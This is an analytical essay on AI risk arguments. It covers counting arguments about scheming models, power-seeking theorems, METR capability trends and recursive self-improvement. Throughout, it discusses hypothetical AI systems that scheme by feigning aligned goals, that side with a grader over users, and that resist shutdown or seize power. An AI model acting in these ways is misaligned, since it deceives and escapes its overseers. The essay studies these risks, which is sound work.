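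The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the principle altogether in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They point out that dice land evenly because people make them that way, and that dividing the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a probability of 50%. Carlsmith asked in reply what they would use instead. His example is a town of 1,000 people, one of whom is a murderer. With no other evidence, it is tempting to give each resident a probability of around 0.1%, though nobody designed the town to make murderers equally likely. He is right that such reasoning is hard to avoid, but a town is already divided into people, and nobody has found an equally natural unit for goals.

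### Would the same count predict that networks never generalise?

Belrose and Pope's main objection is a parody of the counting argument. A neural network generalises if it does well on examples that were not in its training data, and overfits if it has in effect only memorised that data. There are more ways to overfit, because a network that generalises has to treat new examples in a specific way, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything with them. By the logic of the counting argument, training should therefore nearly always produce networks that overfit, but trained networks usually generalise.

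Belrose and Pope count the possible functions for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Each remaining problem has 19,999 possible answers, only one of them correct, so for two problems only one pair of answers in about 400 million is correct. The share of functions that fit the examples and also get more than half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, but the network still learned to generalise.

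Bad networks are possible, so this needs another explanation. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that classified their training examples almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. The parameters of these networks were often close to those of a network that ordinary training had produced and that got 98.5% of new examples right.

Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, replied that the parody is wrong to count functions (complete tables of questions and answers), because many programs can compute the same function. Suppose the training data are points on a straight line and a program is a string of 20 binary digits. Describing the line takes 8 digits, and the other 12 can be anything, so 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 programs have learned the line. Storing the points one by one takes 16 digits, and the last 4 determine what the program does elsewhere, so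 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 programs have memorised them. These 16 may compute 16 different functions, while the 4,096 all compute the same one. Counting functions favours memorising by 16 to 1, but counting programs favours the line by 256 to 1.

Hubinger concluded that a proper count predicts generalisation, so the parody doesn't discredit a proper count of schemers. One of the essay's authors answered that training adjusts the parameters of a network of fixed size rather than searching through programs of different lengths, so a count of programs may have little bearing on it. Hubinger thought he could adapt the count to programs of fixed size, but accepted that he had no airtight proof that deception is likely and expected more from experiments than from theory.

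If simple descriptions have an advantage, schemers might have one too, since a schemer can have a very simple goal. Carlsmith thinks this advantage is tiny, because any capable model has to understand complicated concepts like honesty whether or not it cares about them. He estimates that such a concept uses at most a millionth of a very large model's parameters. A schemer also has to work out that it should play along, which might use a thousandth of the model's computing steps. He calls this a toy calculation, but it suggests a possible reason why training would favor non-schemers.

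Even a slight preference could matter a great deal over a long training run. Carlsmith imagines that there are 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for every other goal, and that each step of gradient descent can halve the range of remaining goals. A hundred steps would then be enough to cancel those odds, and he understands that a large training run might have more than a million. However, the steps help only if they favour non-schemers, and we cannot learn whether they do by counting goals.

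Carlsmith also denied that the parody's failure is much evidence about scheming. Suppose we learn that Bob once had a free afternoon in a city with a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and that he played golf. A guess based on the number of venues would have been wrong, but that hardly affects the chance that he eats Chinese food. To get from "training avoids overfitting" to "training avoids scheming", Belrose and Pope would need to name something that training favours and schemers lack. Consistent behaviour on old and new examples does not clearly qualify, since a schemer is itself consistent in pursuing the same goal throughout.

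The parody refutes the strict counting argument as a general pattern of reasoning, because it shows that one kind of network can be more numerous than another without being more likely. But Belrose and Pope also suggest that the probability of schemers arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. If that estimate rested only on the failure of the counting argument, it would be an argument from fallacy. They briefly offer positive evidence as well. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically when subtle cues show that it could escape. This is the right kind of evidence, but a few short points are not enough to support such a low probability.

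### A theorem about power

Instrumental convergence suggests a way to count goals without sorting them into harmful and harmless. If most goals give a machine reason to stay switched on and gather power, a machine may be dangerous even if its goal sounds innocent. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems to this effect in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, an agent moves between states of its environment, and a reward function gives each state a numerical reward. An optimal agent collects as much reward as possible.

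A small example shows how the theorems work. A robot stands at a fork. Going left turns it off permanently, while going right leads to a corridor with three rooms, any of which it can stay in for ever. Its only objective is its long-run average reward, so only where it ends up matters.

| Choice at the fork | Possible end states | Chance that the best end state is here |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Off | 1/4 |
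| Right | Room A, room B, room C | 3/4 |

If the rewards for the four end states are drawn independently from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The robot will therefore go right three times in four.

The result also holds without drawing the rewards at random. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 10, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The off state gets the 10 in 6 of these, and in the other 18 the robot does best by going right. Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, the choice with more options is optimal in at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the choice with fewer. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) strengthen this result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. In one small environment, they find that avoiding the off state is optimal in at least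 three-quarters of rearrangements. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the off state gives the robot 0.5 on average and the best of the three rooms gives it 0.75, so going right also means seeking power in this sense.

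The mathematics is sound, but "most" here means most rearrangements, with each counted once. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and later that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Predicting how real AI will behave therefore requires the principle of indifference again, or some other reason to think that the goals machines actually get resemble a random shuffle. Turner and colleagues also only conjecture that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

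### What the theorems leave open

Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to theorems of this kind. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he tests Turner and colleagues' theorem with an environment he calls Dreamland. He replaces the off state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent might count sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave them. If the robot at the fork could settle in any of nine Dreamland states, then nine of its twelve possible end states are on the left, and it should now go left three times in four.

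If most AI systems would choose Dreamland, developers could make them safe by telling them about it. If instead a sophisticated system would see that counting sheep for ever is much like being off, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, and the original result is no reason to expect it to avoid shutdown. As with Bob's restaurants, dividing one option into nine changes the count without changing anything the robot is likely to care about.

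Thorstad next uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped those numbers, he would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the share of rearrangements of his values in which he commits a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one, because his values were not assigned at random. Thorstad expects much the same of a superintelligent machine with even an imperfect capacity for moral learning.

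Some of his evidence for that is weak. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understands what people want, which makes some older stories about over-literal machines less plausible. But a schemer would have given the same answer, so the exchange is little evidence of the model's own goals.

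Wanting to stay switched on is also different from wanting to rule the world. Grace's reason was that taking over may not be worth it, and Thorstad adds that an agent may care about other things. He would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the law. The theorem does not show that machines would lack such values.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow studies an imaginary agent, Sia, whose desires are random. Gallow finds that she is biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping her present desires, as Bostrom predicted. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow added that if Sia picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans.

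That is consistent with the result at the fork, because the robot has four plans, each equally likely to be best, and three of them begin by going right. Gallow accepts that a choice that opens up more options is part of more plans. But such a choice also tends to leave more to chance, which counts against it, and he does not know which effect is stronger in general. He argues that disempowering people might even reduce a machine's options, because the machine would have fewer agents to interact with.

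The philosopher Christian Tarsney concluded in 2025 that the idea that agents whose goals differ widely would all want power has some truth, but may not predict much. Without knowing an agent's goals, one cannot always say which of its options gives it more power. For example, a key to a laboratory is worth more than a million dollars to some agents and nothing to others. But Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining almost total power, which are the agents the threat argument is about.

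### Corporations and faces

Applying a counting argument to a case where we already know the answer can show what the argument leaves out. Grace's parallel with corporations, which should destroy the world by the steps of the threat argument, provides such a case. A company's founders could give it any of countless aims, few of which coincide with human welfare. Nearly all would be easier to achieve with more money, more influence and no risk of closure. If counting aims were enough to predict behavior, most companies would be trying to take over.

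Many companies do seek money and influence, so the count has some value. But they rarely go further, because of facts the count leaves out, such as why people set companies up and what the law does to those that misbehave. Without such facts, the argument proves too much. A defender can say that the corresponding facts about AI are worse, because developers have less control over a model's goals than founders have over a company's, and the law would constrain a superhuman machine less. These are substantial claims, and once someone has established them, the count adds little.

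Grace points out that people's values differ, so a future controlled by an AI system whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than one controlled by other people. Showing that nobody can align AI perfectly is therefore not enough to establish the risk. The risk depends on whether developers can get close enough, and nobody knows how close they need to get.

Some writers argue that giving an AI almost the right values would be fatal because human values are fragile. A machine whose values left out our dislike of boredom, for instance, might fill the future with repetitions of one pleasant moment. Grace answers that a system that learns from examples may not make this kind of mistake. A face without a nose does not look human either, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose.

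Critics of her analogy replied that an image generator produces typical faces, whereas a machine pursuing a goal looks for the best possible result. An image that scored as high as possible on a face detector might look nothing like a person. This objection is a good one if the machine pushes its goal to extremes, but the earlier doubts about whether advanced AI would maximise anything apply here too. Grace also makes an exception for a model that only pretends to share our goals, since its real goals could be almost anything.

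### Evidence from trained models

Experiments can show directly which goals training tends to produce. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. When the coin was elsewhere in just a couple of per cent of the training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay notes that an astronomical number of stranger goals would have fitted those levels equally well. The goal the agent first learned was not the intended one, but it was simple and understandable, and a small change to the data corrected it. However, an agent this simple could not have schemed, so its good behaviour offers little reassurance about models that could scheme.

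A more capable model might end up with reward itself as its goal. An experiment could take versions of such a model from successive stages of training and convince each one that its grader and its users want different things. The later versions might side with the grader more often.

Such a result would count against the strict counting argument. Wanting reward is a single, specific goal, so counting individual goals makes it very unlikely, yet training would have pushed the model towards it. The result would also count against the expectation that training produces the intended goal. A model that cares more about its grade than about the people it works for has a goal that can conflict with theirs, and Carlsmith notes that such a model might deceive people to get a reward. The experiment would not rule out scheming, because a schemer would also side with the grader if it thought that its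 grades determined whether its goals survived.

There is some reason to expect a result like this, because more varied training may favour strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A model trained only on chess could do equally well by seeking checkmate or reward. If it is also trained on programming and booking flights, seeking checkmate no longer helps with most of its tasks, but seeking reward still does.

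Experiments on trained models can replace the principle of indifference with evidence about which goals training favours. A theory that predicts such a preference can be tested, unlike a bare count of possible goals. But a trend within one training run doesn't show that the trend will continue in far more capable models, which may also be better at recognising tests. It also doesn't show how far into the future a model's goals extend. A wish for a high grade on the present task may extend no further than the flight-booking agent's goal did. To use such results in step 3, someone would still have to show that training on longer tasks, or some other pressure, would turn a wish for good grades into a goal that gives the model reason to fight people.

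## Extending a growth curve: exponential trends in AI capability

Whatever their goals, AI systems can endanger humanity only if they are capable enough. Step 1 of the threat argument is that people will build AI far more capable than any human. The usual evidence is a graph on which some measure of capability has doubled every few months for years. If that trend continues, AI will soon pass any given level of capability. Critics call this a fallacy because real-world growth eventually levels off. Like most arguments about the future, though, this one does not have to prove its conclusion. How probable the data make a given future level depends on which kinds of growth can be distinguished in the data.

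### Exponential and logistic growth

In the formulas below, *t* is time and τ, the time constant, is the time an exponential takes to grow by a factor of *e* (about 2.72).

| Growth | Formula | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Adds the same amount in every period |
| Exponential | *y* = *ae*<sup>*t*/τ</sup> | Multiplies by the same factor in every period, and doubles every 0.69τ |
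| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a*/(*T* − *t*) | Doubles faster and faster, and becomes infinite at time *T* |
| Logistic | *y* = *L*/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*t* − *m*)/τ</sup>) | Starts like an exponential, reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint *m*, and levels off at the ceiling *L* |

A logistic curve is a kind of sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. Its midpoint is also its inflection point, where it stops getting steeper and starts to flatten. Well before then, it is almost impossible to distinguish from an exponential. With a ceiling of 100, the two compare as follows:

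| Time constants from the midpoint | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −3 | 4.98 | 4.74 |
| −1 | 36.8 | 26.9 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| +1 | 272 | 73 |
| +3 | 2,009 | 95 |

An exponential that matches the early growth of a logistic curve is only 5% higher than that curve three time constants before its midpoint, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. By three time constants after the midpoint, the exponential is 21 times as high as the logistic curve.

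Extending a curve can mislead badly, as one forecast of the world's population shows. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) recounts that population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and that a famous model that von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960 implied that continued hyperbolic growth would make it infinite by 2026. A simple hyperbola, 200 billion divided by the number of years left until 2026, fits those two figures closely, giving 1.6 billion for 1900 and 3.9 billion for 1975. It also gives 200 billion people for 2025 and infinitely many a year later. The population is a little over 8 billion as 2026 nears its end. Growth slowed because birth rates fell, and the formula included nothing about why people have children.

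Anyone who extends a curve should therefore be able to answer these questions:

- What does the vertical axis measure?
- Over what range do the data run?
- Which other curves fit about as well?
- What keeps the growth going?
- How much more growth does the conclusion need?

### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known graph of AI progress comes from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI systems. It shows each leading model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to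 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure that METR used until then. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, most of which involve software, and averages the times of those who succeed. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that for 29% of the tasks METR lacked usable times and relied on an expert's value instead. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success, *p*, falls as the human time in minutes, *t*, rises:

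log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub> *t*

The numbers α and β differ from model to model. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup> minutes. If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 minutes. At an 80% chance of success the left side is 1.39, and the horizon is about 26 minutes. METR's figures for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, are similar, at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% chance and 25 minutes for an 80% chance.

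METR then plots the horizons on a logarithmic axis against the models' release dates, so that exponential growth appears as a straight line. METR does not use the dates to calculate the horizons, so the method does not itself produce the exponential trend. Nguyen and Fithian call the growth "entirely empirical" and do not dispute it.

A model's "time horizon" measures task length by how long people take, not by how long the model can work unattended. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do anything an office worker does in two hours, because the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR compares the models to a new hire or freelance contractor rather than to someone who knows the project. Even among test tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded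 at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Objections to the level and objections to the slope

Many critics object to what METR measures. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are unrealistic, since a program can score all of them and few penalize mistakes, and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that intelligence involves more than software. METR concedes much of this but replies that horizons at 80% success are shorter but grow at a very similar rate, and that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels.

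That reply is important because an error in the level of a curve changes a forecast much less than an error in its slope. If every horizon were 2.3 times shorter than METR reports, AI would reach any given level about 1.2 doublings, or four months, later than the graph suggests. The figure of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) that allowed for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would move the horizons by that factor, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the slope itself might be wrong.

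The writer Ramez Naam objects to both in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses data on real work inside AI companies, where models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that extend METR's trend are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure. A constant ratio would mean a delay of five doublings, or 18 months. But Naam finds that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly than the extended trend between June and October.

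OpenAI's results at lower success rates look different. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), between March and October its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March. If success keeps falling by about 11 percentage points each time the length doubles, the task length at which they succeed 23% of the time doubled roughly twice in seven months, which is close to METR's rate. This calculation is rough, and researchers may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, but it suggests that the growth rate outside the benchmark depends a good deal on how reliable the work has to be.

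The trend probably also depends on the kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Whether every doubling is equally hard

On a logarithmic axis, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 in the length of task AI can complete looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian asked whether the two reflect the same gain in ability. Using METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, they estimated how difficult each task was for AI from which systems had solved it, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except that the typical half-hour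 task was hardly more difficult for AI than the typical two-minute task. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Steady progress can look like a leap where difficulty rises slowly with task length. Suppose AI's ability rises by one point every six months. Suppose also that difficulty rises by one point with each doubling of the time a task takes a human, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only one point in total. The AI's time horizon then goes from 1 minute to 2 in the first six months, from 2 minutes to 30 in the next six, and from 30 minutes to an hour in the six after that.

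This does not undermine the exponential trend so far. Nguyen and Fithian plotted their own estimates of ability on a suitable scale, and the estimates nearly matched METR's horizons. But they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond the longest tasks in the data, which take people about 30 hours. If difficulty levels off there, horizons will rise sharply with little gain in ability, and if it rises more steeply, horizons will stall while AI continues to improve.

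### A sigmoid fitted to the same data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to one that OpenAI released in November 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27.37, compared with 339.93 for METR's exponential. The sigmoid's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published, so they argued that growth might already be slowing.

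These figures look decisive, but they depend on how one measures error. Ge and colleagues measured it in units of time and chose their sigmoid to make it as small as possible. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so that being wrong by a factor of two counts equally whether the horizon is a minute or a day. Suppose three models have horizons of 1, 10 and 100 minutes:

| | Predictions (minutes) | Sum of squared errors, in minutes | Sum of squared errors, in doublings |
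|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A | 2, 20, 110 | 201 | 2.02 |
| Curve B | 1.1, 11, 130 | 901 | 0.18 |

Curve A is wrong by a factor of two for two of the three models, but its total error in minutes is much smaller because the longest horizon dominates the total. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison "is not fair". They present the sigmoid as a plausible alternative that shows how fragile the exponential forecast is, and they accept that continued exponential growth is also plausible.

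Later data give a better test. A logistic curve is above half its ceiling once it passes its midpoint. GPT-5, released two months after the supposed midpoint, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so if the sigmoid passes near that point, its ceiling is below about four and a half hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its graph on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives its horizon as 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours, all of which is above that ceiling.

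METR's doubling times have shortened from seven months to 3.6, which also doesn't fit a logistic curve. Its doubling times should lengthen, because its percentage growth rate falls to half the initial value by the midpoint and keeps falling afterwards.

METR changed its tasks in the meantime, which complicates the comparison. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The 27-hour figure comes from a newer set of tasks, because METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the old one. The single sigmoid still failed as a forecast, because a 20% correction is small next to a gap of this size and Claude Opus 4.6 had passed the predicted ceiling before METR introduced its newest tasks.

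Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which has been tested less. It treats an AI model's capability as the product of two sigmoids, one for basic ability and one for the gain from training in step-by-step reasoning. They prove that a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each sigmoid flattens, and finally levels off. When they fitted the model to METR's data, the inflection point was November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened, so the two forecasts had been diverging for less than five months by the time of METR's November report. The continued fast growth counts against the second model as well, but Ge and colleagues allowed that another breakthrough as large as reasoning could keep growth going.

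### AI 2027 and shrinking doubling times

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, drew on a timeline model in which horizons could grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

If the next doubling of the horizon takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + … = 3.6/(1 − 0.9) = 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in three years. The starting level makes no difference as long as the next doubling takes the same time. A system that can manage only 27-second tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that can manage 27-hour tasks.

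This resembles the population model, but an infinite time horizon is less absurd than an infinite number of people. A system that can plan, check and correct its own work for a year may need little extra ability to do so for ten years. Difficulty would then almost stop rising with task length, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes, and a limited gain in ability would lengthen the horizon without limit. So it is not fallacious to assume that doubling times shrink, but the assumption needs evidence about long tasks, which a good fit to short ones does not provide.

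When GPT-5 came out, critics thought the steeper curve had already failed. In a discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one commenter compared GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80% success with the four hours that the steeper line on *AI 2027*'s graph showed for the end of 2025, and could not see how any model would get there in time. Another noted that scores on a programming benchmark were also well below the scenario's trend. By Naam's account, METR's measure reached four hours early in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, so the line was too optimistic by only months. The line has been less accurate since then, as Naam says the original forecast had AI by now completing software tasks several months long, far above 27 hours.

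The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that AI now speeds up AI research roughly twofold, which is several months ahead of *AI 2027*'s timeline on this measure. *AI 2027* has revised its forecasts since 2025, and its latest update, in November 2026, moved them towards earlier dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction but, unlike the update, thinks full automation of AI research in 2027 is less than 50% likely. He also warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can shift the predicted dates dramatically. This is a good reason to distrust any single date from such a model.

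### How much further the trend has to go

No exponential lasts forever, which is the simplest objection to all these forecasts, but the threat argument requires only that AI reach some dangerous level before growth stops. Bacteria in a patient's blood also stop multiplying eventually, but they may kill the patient first. A critic who concludes that growth will end before AI becomes dangerous, just because it must end at some point, is also making an unsupported leap. Thorstad's demand that defenders show fast growth continuing over many orders of magnitude applies to an intelligence explosion, which is a stronger claim than step 1.

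To see how much depends on the curve, suppose the dangerous level is a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year. Reaching it from 27 hours would take 6.2 more doublings.

| Assumption about growth | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting from 3.6 months | 17 months |
| Every doubling takes 3.6 months | 22 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last, starting from 3.6 months | 29 months |
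| Every doubling takes seven months, as in 2019–2025 | 43 months |
| Logistic growth with a ceiling of 570 hours | Never |

The first four assumptions give dates that differ by about two years, which matters a great deal for policy but hardly at all for whether people will build such systems. The last assumption, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 570 hours, does matter for whether they will. Such a curve would now be about three time constants before its midpoint and only 5% below an exponential, so METR's data could not be used to tell the two apart. METR says it has no reason to fit a logistic curve, since it sees no slowdown and tiny changes in the data would produce wildly different ceilings. Both observations are correct, but they show only that nobody can find the ceiling from the graph, and there might still be one at 570 hours or at 50,000.

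Knowing what drives the growth would help in judging whether it will continue. Newsroom America reports that much of the recent gain in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts. This method is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction, so the growth it produces could continue for software tasks while judgement lags behind. AI's own contribution to research may be another source of growth. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) cites an estimate that this contribution could account for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration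 compounds.

The choice of 2,000 hours was also arbitrary. A system that can complete a year-long programming project half the time may still be poor at persuasion or strategy, and a large team of systems with much shorter horizons might already be dangerous. Until supporters say which tasks an AI system would have to complete to be a threat, and how reliably, they could not work out when step 1 comes true even from a perfect forecast of METR's graph.

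## Self-improving AI and the assumption of accelerating growth

Past progress in AI came mostly from human researchers, so extending the trend may mislead once AI systems do much of that work. Good expected an intelligence explosion at that point, in which AI systems that improve AI make progress accelerate. The fast version of step 4 often relies on such an explosion. Critics answer that acceleration does not follow from AI systems improving AI. Progress could slow down even if every machine were better than its designer, because each improvement might be smaller than the last or take longer.

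### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's remark into an explicit argument. Its main assumption, the proportionality thesis, is that whenever a system becomes more intelligent, its ability to design other intelligent systems grows at least in proportion. Under this assumption, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 such generations, the latest machine would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designer.

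If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are. Chalmers raises this possibility himself and replies briefly that Alan Turing's design ability was only slightly different from an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance.

Thorstad objects that this example is a single, favourable data point. It comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that returns will hold up over dozens of generations. He also alleges an equivocation, because the thesis is about intelligence but the example is about design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

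Using "design ability" in both places removes the equivocation, and Chalmers offers a repair of this kind. He restates the argument for any ability that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability, such as programming, and adds the premise that other important abilities rise with it. Thorstad replies that the Turing example doesn't support this version either, because Turing's computers may have had no design ability at all and his own advantage over an average person was arguably not small. That seems right, but it shows only that the thesis lacks support, not that it is false. Chalmers also points out that the thesis only needs to hold for enough generations to produce a superintelligence.

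Even if the argument holds, it does not guarantee acceleration. A gain of 10% per generation is ordinary exponential growth if every generation takes the same time. To get acceleration, Chalmers combines the argument with an older one about speed. Suppose AIs working as researchers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two years, but the researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would prevent this, but he doubts that human thought is anywhere near the physical limits.

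### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes the process with an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The equation makes no prediction without an assumption about how these two quantities change as the system improves.

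In Bostrom's example, people working alone would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months. The machine then becomes able to contribute as much as they do, and its contribution grows in proportion to its intelligence. Meanwhile, recalcitrance falls, so that a machine twice as intelligent takes half as much effort to improve by one further unit. If *I* is the machine's intelligence as a multiple of its starting level and *t* is the time in months, this gives

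*dI*/*dt* = 0.0385 × (1 + *I*) × *I*

The 1 in brackets represents people's effort, and the *I* beside it represents the machine's. The final *I* represents falling recalcitrance, and 0.0385 is set so that people working alone would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months. With the machine contributing, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level shortly before 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

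Different assumptions about recalcitrance produce very different results from the same starting point:

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Intelligence after 18 months | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | Infinite | Hyperbolic |
| Stays the same | 3 times the starting level | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion | 2.1 times the starting level | Linear |

Bostrom does not present the infinity as a forecast. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a defence of Bostrom by a research institute that works on AI risk, notes that he calls his equations "intended for illustration only" and says that growth would slow near the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. It also denies that his conclusion requires intelligence to be a single number.

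But Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely. *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of the relevant chapter, explains that a fast takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The conclusion therefore needs evidence that recalcitrance will be low. One contributor to *Superintelligence 6* found the case weak, partly because some of Bostrom's suggested sources of rapid progress, such as a store of content that a machine has not yet absorbed, can provide a gain only once. Thorstad makes a similar point about the idea that a machine could improve by reading the whole Library of Congress. He says that humanity already has the library and has made only limited progress with it.

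Bostrom also appeals to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He reasons that if software improves too, capacity might double every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean recalcitrance falls as capacity rises. Thorstad answers that effort was far from constant. The research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so he concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

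This correction goes too far, because Thorstad confuses the effort needed for a doubling with the effort needed for one more unit. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about 3 million, so a doubling at the end of that period added about 3 million times as many transistors as one at the start. If a doubling took 18 times as much effort by the end, the effort per extra transistor fell by a factor of more than 160,000. Measured in transistors, recalcitrance fell almost as fast as Bostrom assumed, and his model would still reach infinity, only later. Thorstad's other objection to the passage, that doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not make a machine twice as intelligent, is better.

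### Thorstad's reasons to expect a slowdown

Thorstad raises five objections to what he calls the singularity hypothesis, which holds that self-improvement will produce accelerating growth until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. The other four are reasons to expect growth to slow.

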